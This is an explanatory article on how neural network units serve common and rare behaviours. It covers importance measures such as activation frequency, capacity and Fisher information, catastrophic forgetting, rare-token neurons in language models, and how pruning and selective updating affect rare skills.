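# Separating the parts of a neural network that carry common and rare behaviours, and using the split to protect learned skills

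## What it means for a unit to serve a common or a rare behaviour

A trained neural network does some things on nearly every input and others only rarely. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, constantly has to choose between "a" and "an" but rarely has to name the composer of a particular opera. Researchers want to know whether common and rare behaviours depend on different parts of the network. If they do, an engineer teaching the network something new could choose which parts to change and do less damage to its existing skills.

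The parts to be separated are units, also called neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The output is the unit's activation, and the unit counts as active on an input when its activation is above zero. The outgoing weights then scale the activation to give the amount the unit adds to each number the next layer receives.

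A unit's incoming or outgoing weights can mislead when looked at alone. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, therefore treat the incoming weights, the activation and the outgoing weights as a single object.

The weights start random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, a loss function turns its errors into one number, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, starting from weights that are already trained.

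Nothing in this procedure protects old skills, because the loss measures errors only on the new examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, describe how a network abruptly loses knowledge of an old task when training on a new one overwrites weights that were important for the old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, divided ten classes of small photographs into five two-way choices and trained a network on the five in turn. At the end, its average accuracy across all five was 69.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When training used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most to old tasks, the average was 84.9%.

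Mixing old examples in with the new ones also prevents forgetting, but the old examples must have been kept, and retraining on all of them is slow. Holding the weights fixed would stop the network from learning anything new. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trace forgetting to the stability-plasticity dilemma: a network that has learned to classify birds needs large enough weight changes to learn flowers, but large changes disrupt what it knows about birds.

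Selective updating is meant to avoid the dilemma by letting some weights change and restricting changes to others. The hope is that a network has a set of major units that carry the common behaviours, and that the remaining units can absorb new learning with little harm to existing skills. But if the remaining units carry the rare behaviours, freezing the major units and training everything else protects the common skills while putting the rare ones at risk.

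Some evidence points towards a split of this kind. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of units that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. Among roughly 430,000 units, they found 17 that ranked among the five most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. They also found thousands of small groups with narrow functions, such as closing a parenthesis or completing the phrase "each other". But the groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, so most of the model's behaviour remains unassigned.

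### Three ways to call a unit "major"

The easiest measure is activation frequency, the share of inputs on which a unit is active. *PowerInfer* (2023), a system for running large language models on a consumer graphics card, uses it to separate "hot" neurons, which fire on most inputs, from "cold" ones, whose firing depends on the input. Cold neurons made up 74% of the total in OPT-30B, a ReLU model, but only 31% in a version of LLaMA2-70B with a smoother activation function. Smooth functions rarely output exactly zero, so in such models whether a neuron counts as active depends partly on the chosen threshold.

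Frequency also leaves out what the unit does when it fires. A unit with tiny outgoing weights can be active all day and change almost nothing. Capacity, in Mobahi and Bartlett's sense, corrects for this by multiplying the length of the outgoing weight vector by the root mean square of the activation $h$ over the inputs:

$$\text{capacity} = \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}$$

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) argues for a similar product of activation and outgoing weights. Activation shows how strongly a unit responds, the outgoing weights show how much that response could affect later units, and neither is much use alone. Mobahi and Bartlett mainly use capacity to decide what to remove from a network, but it can also help decide what to freeze. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and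 colleagues (2026) count seven different quantities called "capacity" in this literature, so the word needs some care.

Sensitivity is a property of weights, and it concerns change: how much would the network's output shift if this weight moved a little? The usual measure is the Fisher information. For a weight $w$, van de Ven gives it as

$$F_w = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^{2}\right]$$

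Here $x$ is an input from the old data and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to output $y$. The Fisher information is the squared rate at which the log-probability of an output changes as the weight moves, averaged first over the outputs, in proportion to the network's own probabilities, and then over the inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, so a large value means that the loss rises steeply when the weight moves either way.

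These measures can give completely different results. For example, three ReLU units might feed one output. When a unit is active, its activation is 1 and so is the input to each of its incoming weights. Unit A is active on 90% of inputs and has a small outgoing weight, B is active on 10% and has a larger one, and C is active on 1% and has the largest.

| Unit | Active on | Outgoing weight | Capacity | Fisher, outgoing weight | Fisher, incoming weight |
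|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Ranking the units by frequency gives the order A, B, C, while ranking them by capacity gives B, C, A. Unit A has the lowest capacity because its outgoing weight is only 0.1, which is too small for its constant activity to offset. Its capacity is 0.1 × √0.9, or about 0.095, compared with 2 × √0.01, or 0.2, for unit C.

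The two Fisher columns assume squared error, which treats the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher information of an outgoing weight is then the mean squared activation. With activations of 0 or 1, this is the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so unit A ranks first. A change to an incoming weight affects the output through the outgoing weight, so the incoming weight's Fisher information includes the square of the outgoing weight. For unit A this gives 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, which ranks last. A method that adds up Fisher information over a whole unit therefore mixes sensitivity to its outgoing weights with sensitivity to its incoming weights, which can be very different.

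The last column matches the square of the capacity only because the example uses simple numbers. Doubling A's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight, as before, leaves its capacity at 0.095. But it raises the Fisher information of the outgoing weight fourfold, to 3.6, and cuts that of the incoming weight to a quarter. This may not be a defect of the Fisher measure, because gradient descent moves weights, and the same small step has a different effect in the rescaled network. Capacity measures how much a unit contributes now, while Fisher information measures how fragile that contribution is.

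In a real network, the choice of measure matters a good deal. Shilov and colleagues used several scores to pick the top five units per layer on each prompt, then built groups from units that kept turning up together. A group passed their test if deleting it changed the prediction and if keeping it, while deleting nearly everything else in the same layers, preserved the prediction. Groups built from activation size alone passed on 2.72% of prompts. Weighting activation by the length of the outgoing weights, which is close to capacity measured one prompt at a time, gave 2.74%. Multiplying activation by the gradient of the prediction gave 9.94%. Groups with their members shuffled at random passed on 2.91%, slightly better than either score without a gradient. A unit can make a large contribution that later layers cancel or don't use, and neither frequency nor capacity measures this.

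### How averaging discounts rare behaviours

All three measures are averages over data, and this has a consequence for rare behaviours whichever one is in use. Suppose that each input calls for one behaviour, that behaviour $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the inputs, and that a unit or weight has an average score of $S_k$ on those inputs. Its overall score is

$$S = \sum_k p_k S_k$$

When a unit's importance is averaged over all inputs, a skill needed on 1% of them gets 1% of the weight. If one unit scores 1 on each of the common 99% of inputs and another scores 50 on each of the remaining 1%, and both score 0 elsewhere, their averages are 0.99 and 0.5. The second unit would be sacrificed first, even though it matters fifty times as much on the inputs where it is used.

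In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) write a network's expected loss as a sum over discrete skills, each weighted by the fraction of samples that depend on it. They assume that these fractions follow a power law, so a few skills are needed very often and many others rarely. They trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies also followed a power law, with an exponent that made the hundredth most common subtask about 630 times less frequent than the first. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

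Michaud and colleagues found that, in natural text, the loss on most words improves at several model sizes rather than at one, which suggests that most predictions draw on more than one skill. If so, the sum over behaviours is only an approximation. Behaviours are still weighted by frequency, because any average over inputs counts each input equally.

How much a unit's frequency affects its score depends on what is averaged. In the three-unit example, the mean size of the contribution is 0.09 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.02 for C, which puts C last. Capacity averages the squares of the contributions before taking the root, which gives more weight to large, infrequent contributions, so C ranks above A. Averaging only over the inputs on which a unit is active removes the effect of frequency and gives 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, the reverse of the frequency ranking.

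Engineers meet this problem when they shrink mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. An expert is much bigger than a unit, but its use can be counted in the same way. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports how often each expert of DeepSeek-V2-Lite was used on a set of mathematics problems. Several experts handled more than 10% of the tokens, while many handled less than 2%. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts reduced performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%, even though those experts were rarely used.

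One remedy is to average a unit's score only over the inputs that activate it. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes REAP, which scores an expert by its router weight and activation size, averaged over the tokens that reach it. This helps keep rarely used experts that have large effects. Another remedy is to score units separately for each group of data, as *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does for neurons and domains of text. Adding up a neuron's scores lets the domains with the largest totals dominate, so the alternative is to divide each score by its domain's total and keep the neuron's highest result. A neuron that matters greatly to one small domain can then score as high as one that matters a little to all of them.

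Both remedies have drawbacks. Grouping the data requires knowing the domains in advance, and a rare behaviour that nobody listed stays hidden inside a larger group. Scores for rare behaviours are also noisy, because a skill used on 1% of inputs appears only about ten times in a sample of a thousand. The plain average is a good guide for anyone who only cares about average performance. It becomes misleading when a method uses it to decide what is safe to overwrite and then reports retention as an average over the same data, because rare skills then get as little weight in the test as they did in the score.

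### When one unit serves several behaviours

So far each unit has had one job, but real units often have several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap. This overlap causes interference, where reading off one feature also picks up a little of another.

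Features stored together interfere less often when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss the smallest case, two features stored in one number. The number is the first feature minus the second, and each feature is either zero or positive. The number is therefore positive if only the first is present and negative if only the second is, so a pair of ReLU units can recover each feature exactly. Recovery fails only when both are present. If the features are independent, this happens on a quarter of inputs when each occurs on half of them, but on only one input in ten thousand when each occurs on 1%. Rare features are therefore better suited to sharing a direction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also points out, while frequent features have more need of their own.

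Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested whether accuracy suffers when features share units. They trained a network with eight hidden units to recognise whether any one of eight groups of four inputs was fully switched on, and it reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split every unit in two without adding any non-zero weights. When the split kept each group's inputs together, accuracy rose to 99.4%. Even a random split raised it to 88.7%, so a fair part of the gain came from fewer collisions between features, however the inputs were arranged. These are toy networks with known features, and the case is less settled in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that superposition in those models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove it because, as Shi and colleagues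 explain, even features at right angles to each other will look mixed if their directions do not line up with individual units.

For selective updating, why behaviours share a unit matters less than the fact that they do. If a unit serves one common behaviour and three rare ones, its averaged score almost entirely reflects the common one, but freezing or changing the unit affects all four.

One behaviour can also be spread over several units. Shilov and colleagues studied six units, in six different layers, that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They switched off nearly everything else in those layers, then removed members of the group and measured how far the predictions moved by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence averaged 4.56 with all six units removed, but stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 with any single one removed, about the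 same as with the full group. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Scores for single units therefore call for some caution. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to measure them directly by removing units from a model with about 250,000 of them and checking how well it still predicted worked reasoning. The median effect of removing one unit was 0.000024, well under the 0.0001 that rounding-sized differences can produce. Removing a hundred units together made the predictions worse in 45 of 50 trials, yet the sum of their individual effects predicted an improvement every time. A ranking of single units may still identify a useful group, but confirming this requires testing the whole group together.

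A group of units can be a module in two senses, which are easily confused. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, define structural modularity as dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between them. Researchers often summarise this pattern in a score called Q. A network is functionally modular to the degree that its groups perform distinct functions, so that damage to one leaves the others' functions intact. The six units behind "an" are a functional group in roughly this sense. Shilov and colleagues found them through their joint influence on predictions and did not examine their wiring.

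A network can be wired as separate modules without the modules specialising. Béna and Goodman built networks from two modules of 25 units, showed each module its own handwritten digit, and set a task that in principle required the two to exchange a single bit of information. With about a tenth of the possible connections between the modules in place, each module still carried a good deal of information about the other's digit. Clear specialisation appeared only when almost none of those connections were present.

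## Neurons that fire often and neurons that matter for rare words

Researchers have sorted language model neurons in two ways relevant to common and rare behaviours. Engineers count how often each neuron fires so they can make models run faster. Interpretability researchers cancel a neuron's signal and measure how much the model's predictions of rare words change. A neuron can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on the other.

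### Counting activations

*PowerInfer* sorts neurons into hot ones, which fire often, and cold ones, which fire less, so that large models can run on ordinary PCs. A graphics card computes quickly but often lacks the memory for a whole model. A 24-gigabyte card, for example, holds only 37% of a model with 30 billion parameters. Older software puts some layers on the card and leaves the rest to the PC's main processor, which then accounts for 98% of the computing time. PowerInfer instead splits each layer, putting the hot neurons on the card and leaving the processor to handle the cold ones when they fire.

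PowerInfer sorted neurons into hot and cold by running about a million tokens of Wikipedia through three models and counting how often each neuron fired. The neurons are in each layer's MLP block, which processes one token at a time after the attention block has gathered information from earlier tokens. The hot neurons are the most active ones that together produce 80% of all activations, and the rest are cold.

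| Model | Activation function | Hot neurons, one MLP block | Hot neurons, whole model | Average hot neuron compared with average cold one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 26% | 17% | fires 20 times as often |
| LLaMA2-70B | ReGLU (based on ReLU) | 43% | 26% | fires 11 times as often |
| LLaMA2-70B | SwiGLU (smooth) | 69% | 75% | fires 1.3 times as often |

The last column follows from the whole-model shares. In OPT-30B, 17% of the neurons produce 80% of the activations. In the SwiGLU model it takes 75%, close to the 80% that equal firing would give. Sorting neurons by firing frequency therefore separates them well in ReLU models like OPT-30B, but hardly at all in the smoother SwiGLU model.

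The set of hot neurons looked stable across subjects. On datasets that test knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, the most active 20% of neurons overlapped by more than 90%, and *PowerInfer* attributes this pattern to the model rather than to any dataset. But the figure covers only the most active neurons, so the activity of the cold neurons could differ a great deal from task to task without changing it.

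PowerInfer defines its "neuron impact" score only as activation frequency. For speeding up a model, this score did better than random assignment. With neurons assigned to the graphics card at random, PowerInfer ran Falcon-40B 7.80 times as fast as the standard software. Assigning them by frequency, while also limiting traffic between the card and the processor, raised this to 11.69 times.

PowerInfer keeps all the cold neurons, so none of this shows that they are unimportant. A small predictor estimates which neurons will fire on the next token, and the system skips only those predicted to stay silent. A cold neuron that a rare skill depends on is therefore still available when the skill is needed. Across five models, the largest drop in average accuracy on five standard tests was less than one percentage point.

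### Why a fixed list was not enough

In *Kairox*, Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed list of hot neurons works poorly while a model generates text. They tested OPT-6.7B, which has 16,384 neurons in each layer, with 2,000 hot neurons per layer kept on the card. In the first layer, the number of active cold neurons jumped from almost zero to more than 3,000 between one token and the next. These jumps came in bursts as the text's subject shifted, and the slow processor had to handle the extra neurons. Within one 256-token passage, the time per token varied from about 50 to nearly 200 milliseconds.

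Running several prompts at once increased the processor's computing time, since each prompt activates its own neurons. The time rose from 103 milliseconds with one prompt to 552 milliseconds with twenty.

These results are compatible with PowerInfer's 90% overlap, which describes the neurons that fire most over many thousands of tokens. The bursts concern the neurons active at one moment in one passage. Jiang and colleagues also used more than 400,000 activation sequences to measure how likely a neuron is to fire again soon after firing. Among the coldest 70% of neurons, the probability dropped below 0.2 after two tokens. Many fired once and then stopped, while others stayed active for a while.

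Kairox therefore replaces the fixed list with a running score that favours recent activity:

$$S_{t+1} = \lambda S_t + (1-\lambda)A_t$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if the neuron fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the score changes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a neuron that has not fired for a long time scores 0.5 after firing once and 0.75 after firing twice in a row. Kairox moves neurons to the card only if their score exceeds a threshold set slightly above what a single firing would give, which excludes those that fire once and stop. In practice, it scores and moves small groups of neurons that tend to fire together. Kairox ran up to 3.70 times as fast as PowerInfer.

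A neuron that serves one rare subject might well behave like this, inactive in most texts and then firing often for a paragraph. This is a guess, because Jiang and colleagues did not examine what individual neurons do. But their measurements show that a neuron with a low overall count can still have periods of heavy use.

### Cancelling a neuron's signal

Researchers can find out what a neuron contributes by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses ablation to look for neurons that affect rare words. It takes its method from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to tokens in general.

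Both teams worked on the last MLP block, where ablation is simple. Every neuron adds its output to the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that all layers read and add to. After the last block, the model rescales this list and converts it into a probability for every possible next token. No later layer reads the neuron's output, so a single correction to the final list $x$ is enough to cancel neuron $i$:

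$$\tilde{x} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the neuron's activation on the current token, $\bar{n}_i$ is its average activation over a sample of text, and $w_i$ is its list of outgoing weights. The correction replaces the neuron's activation with its average, so the neuron no longer carries any information about that token.

The model then predicts the next token from $\tilde{x}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so halving that probability adds 0.69. A neuron's influence is the average size of the change in loss:

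$$\text{influence}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

Liu and colleagues took this average over only the rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. This keeps common words from dominating the score, much as scoring each group of data separately does. They first defined "rare" tokens as correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the training text's vocabulary. In a second study, *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) discarded the rarest tokens, which behaved erratically. They counted the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and everything above it as common. The overall pattern held at several other cut-offs.

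The measure records the size of the change but not its direction, so a neuron that makes rare words less likely can score as high as one that makes them more likely. Liu and colleagues call these suppressing and boosting neurons. The difference matters when using the measure to choose which neurons to protect, because removing a suppressing neuron may improve the model's predictions of rare words.

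Replacing an activation with its average also misses neurons whose activation is the same on every token. For such a neuron, $\bar{n}_i = n_i$, so its influence is zero however large its outgoing weights are. PowerInfer's count would rank the same neuron at the top. An engineer who froze only the most influential neurons would leave it unprotected, even though overwriting its weights could damage every prediction the model makes.

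Influence is also an average over rare tokens, so the method is better at finding neurons that affect many rare words than neurons that affect only one.

### A plateau of influential neurons

Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by influence and plotted influence against rank, with both axes logarithmic. For rare words, the curve had three parts. In the middle, the points followed a straight line:

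$$\log(\text{influence}) \approx -\kappa \log(\text{rank}) + \beta$$

A straight line on such a plot means that influence follows a power law, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply it falls. A small group at the top of the ranking, which Liu and colleagues call the plateau, lay above the line. In the rapid-decay part at the bottom, influence fell much faster than the power law. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they put 1.7% of the last block's neurons in the plateau, about 11% in the power-law part and 87.4% in the rapid decay.

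The word "plateau" is slightly misleading, because the curve keeps roughly the same slope there but sits higher than the extended line. *Distributed Specialization* reports the same three parts in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, but a smooth power law with no plateau for common words.

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) gives a slope of $\kappa = 1.84$ for common words. At that slope, the tenth most influential neuron has only about a seventieth of the first one's influence, so common words also depend heavily on a few neurons. Rare words differ in that their 15 to 20 most influential neurons exceed the fitted line by more than 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, each of these neurons has more than 1.6 times the influence that the line predicts.

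It is unclear where the plateau ends. Pythia-410M has 4,096 neurons in its last MLP block, so 1.7% would be about 70 neurons, well above the 15 to 20 in Liu's later paper. *Distributed Specialization* gives around 1%. The lift can be real despite these differences, but a method that froze the plateau neurons would have to choose a cutoff.

The plateau forms gradually. Liu and colleagues repeated the ranking on copies of the Pythia models saved during training. Early on, the leading neurons lay close to the line. The first few then rose above it, and by late training roughly the top 20 had. This timing fits *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which reports that language models learn rare tokens much later than frequent ones.

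The influential neurons' weights also developed differently. Liu and colleagues measured how the variation in a group's weights was divided among directions. In the rare-token groups, a few directions accounted for a much larger share of the variation than in random groups, and this gap persisted after the early phase of training. The researchers suggest that this pattern may be connected to the neurons' specialisation, but they don't claim to know how.

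### Do these neurons serve only rare words?

Liu concludes that the plateau neurons are largely inactive when the model processes common words. The main evidence is that the two rankings have different shapes, but the same neurons could top both rankings, with a larger lead on rare words. Settling this would require checking whether the same neurons top both rankings, or cancelling the plateau neurons as a group and measuring how much the model's performance on common words drops, and the three papers report neither test.

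Some neurons are important for nearly everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) studied 21 language models and reports that masking as few as three neurons can ruin a model with billions of parameters. In three models with 70 billion parameters, performance collapsed on all seven tasks tested. Such a neuron would also have a large influence on rare words, but it would be wrong to call it a rare-word specialist.

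Stolfo and colleagues offer another explanation. In the last block of Pythia-410M, they found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower the score of every token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model's uncertainty about the next token is high, its predictions tend to follow how common each token is overall. These neurons move the predictions towards or away from that frequency distribution. One such neuron could strongly affect the predictions for thousands of rare words without storing information about any particular word.

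Stolfo and colleagues also studied "entropy neurons", which affect the loss by making the model more or less confident while mostly leaving its first choice unchanged. Some rare-token neurons may therefore be general controls on confidence. Losing one would then slightly worsen predictions of many rare words, whereas losing a neuron that stored a particular word would remove a specific skill.

Circuits with different structures can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were. For each frequency band, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to do the task. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in structure between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger.

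The differences mattered little, because connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the reverse. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method found two separate mechanisms in small networks trained to use two separate rules, which shows that it could detect real differences.

Makou and colleagues took the parts identified using rare words and tested them on common words, which showed that the apparent specialisation was false. The rare-token studies are missing this check. However, Makou and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single piece, so their result does not rule out specialised neurons inside a block.

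### Do they act together, and do they form a module?

Liu and colleagues next asked whether the influential neurons work as a group. They recorded each neuron's activations across many contexts and counted the independent patterns needed to account for 95% of the variation. If neurons tend to rise and fall together, fewer patterns are needed. *Distributed Specialization* reports that, across all five models, plateau groups needed 72% to 81% as many patterns as they had neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups.

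Neurons within the boosting and suppressing groups are only weakly coordinated. The main text of *Emergent Specialization* reports a cosine similarity of 0.41 within these groups, against 0.03 for random neurons. The paper's appendix gives correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052 within the groups, and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than in the random group. The two measures may differ because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract each neuron's average activation, so two neurons that are both usually active can look similar even if they vary independently.

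Liu and colleagues also state that rare-token neurons tend not to fire at the same time as other neurons. But the correlations in their appendix are between −0.004 and 0.006, which suggests that the two sets are unrelated.

To test for clustering, *Distributed Specialization* treated plateau neurons as nodes in a network, with strong links between neurons whose activity was similar. An algorithm divided the nodes into communities, and the modularity score Q measured how much more linkage fell inside communities than chance would produce. Plateau neurons scored between 0.27 and 0.39 and random neurons between 0.15 and 0.19, but only one of the five differences, in Pythia-2.8B, was statistically significant. The paper concludes that rare-token neurons are spread out and do not form a module.

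That conclusion is too strong given these numbers. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries if there were no real difference. Using a different measure of similarity, Liu found a clearer null result in GPT-2 XL, where two plateau groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 and random neurons scored 0.09. The differences in Pythia-410M were similarly small.

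Both tests used networks that contained only plateau neurons, so a high Q would mean that the plateau splits into several communities. Q would be low if the plateau neurons all belonged to one tight module, because there would be nothing to split. The tests therefore give evidence against several modules within the plateau, but they cannot distinguish scattered neurons from a single module. Testing for a single module would require including the rest of the block.

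"Scattered" also cannot refer to location. Neurons in an MLP block have no meaningful positions, since reordering them along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. The tests measure whether neurons are active together and do not examine wiring, which general tests for modules often include.

Liu also looked for a dedicated route into these neurons. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar (correlation 0.89). In GPT-2 XL, switching off the attention head with the greatest effect lowered plateau activity by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head. Removing every head in a layer lowered it by 45%. No single head appears to route rare words to these neurons, which makes a specialised module with its own input path less likely.

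### Overwriting the neurons that fire least

*Controlled Forgetting* (Allred and Roy, 2019) uses frequency differently, to decide what a network may forget. Its network is a spiking neural network, whose neurons build up charge from incoming pulses and fire when they reach a threshold. The network had a single layer, and each neuron's incoming weights formed a template of a handwritten digit. The neuron with the closest template tended to fire first and inhibit the others. Its weights then moved a little towards the image, so ordinary learning changed only the neurons that responded.

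When an unfamiliar image matches no template, no neuron in the layer fires. An extra neuron, modelled on dopamine signals in the brain, then stimulates all the others until one responds. That neuron's learning rate rises temporarily, so the new image largely replaces its old template. Each time a neuron fires, its link from the dopamine neuron weakens relative to the other links, so the neurons that have fired least receive the strongest stimulation and do most of the new learning.

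Allred and Roy showed each network all the zeros, then all the ones, and so on up to nine, without returning to earlier digits or signalling when the digit changed. The largest network, with 6,400 neurons, reached 95.36% accuracy on new images of all ten digits. Across seven network sizes, accuracy averaged only 1.17% lower than when the digits came in mixed order, and it did not collapse on any single digit. They did not compare their rule with overwriting neurons at random, so it is unclear how much choosing neurons by firing frequency contributed to these results.

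The method is designed to forget rare knowledge first. Allred and Roy use a low firing count as a proxy for "outlier" information, and argue that forgetting outliers can help a network generalise. In a small demonstration with 100 neurons, the first templates to disappear were odd-looking digits. By the time the network was learning threes, it had no old outliers left to overwrite and began to overwrite good templates of earlier digits.

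This is a sensible trade for handwritten digits, because an unusual way of writing a seven appears in few test images and failing to recognise it barely changes the average accuracy. But neurons that respond to a useless oddity can have the same low firing count as neurons that support a rarely needed but very valuable skill. A medical system might see a dangerous disease once in ten thousand cases, and such a rule would overwrite the neurons that recognise it before most others.

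A wrong label also does far more harm here than in PowerInfer, where treating a useful neuron as cold only slows the model down. The digit experiment could not reveal this problem because the ten digits appear about equally often. A better test would include only a few examples of one digit in training, continue training on other digits, and then report accuracy on the rare digit separately.

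## What pruning removes first

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. Most methods score every weight or unit and delete the ones with the lowest scores. If average accuracy barely changes, the deleted parts may have done nothing, or they may have carried behaviours too rare to affect the average. An engineer could safely have overwritten them with new skills only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers look at which inputs the pruned network gets wrong.

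### Deleting the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value. The engineer first picks a sparsity, the share of weights to delete. At 50% sparsity, the program ranks all the weights by size, ignoring their signs, and sets a threshold $\tau$ that half of them fall below. It then multiplies each weight $\theta_i$ by a mask:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\theta_i| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

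Pruning the two weights closest to zero turns 0.9, −0.6, 0.05 and −0.02 into 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. Some engineers prune once, after training. Others gradually set more weights to zero during training, which gives the remaining weights time to adjust.

Magnitude pruning removes small weights on the assumption that they add little to the next sum. But a small weight can multiply a large input, and rescaling a ReLU unit can push its outgoing weights below the pruning threshold without changing what the network computes. Other methods use more than the weight's size. Wanda multiplies it by the typical size of the weight's input, and SNIP multiplies it by the gradient of the loss. HOPE deletes units with low capacity, and some methods remove directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

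### Stable accuracy, different mistakes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined how pruning affects individual images and classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity, pruning by magnitude during training. An image counted as affected if the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy.

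| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights deleted | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% deleted | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% deleted | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% deleted | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits, none deleted | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only four percentage points, but about one test image in ten changed its usual label.

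The last row is a check on noise. Rounding weights from 32 bits to 16 should hardly alter a network, yet it affected more images than deleting 30% of the weights. The test for classes used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as affected by chance. The effect of 30% pruning is therefore hard to tell from noise, but the effects at 70% and 90% are clearly real.

The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which were right on only 39.81% of those affected at 90% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of what the networks lost was not useful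 knowledge.

An atypical image can belong to a common class. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on text, using two kinds of language model and eight pruning methods. The texts affected by pruning tended to be longer and harder to read. In the two datasets they analysed by class, affected texts appeared in classes of every frequency, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most common classes.

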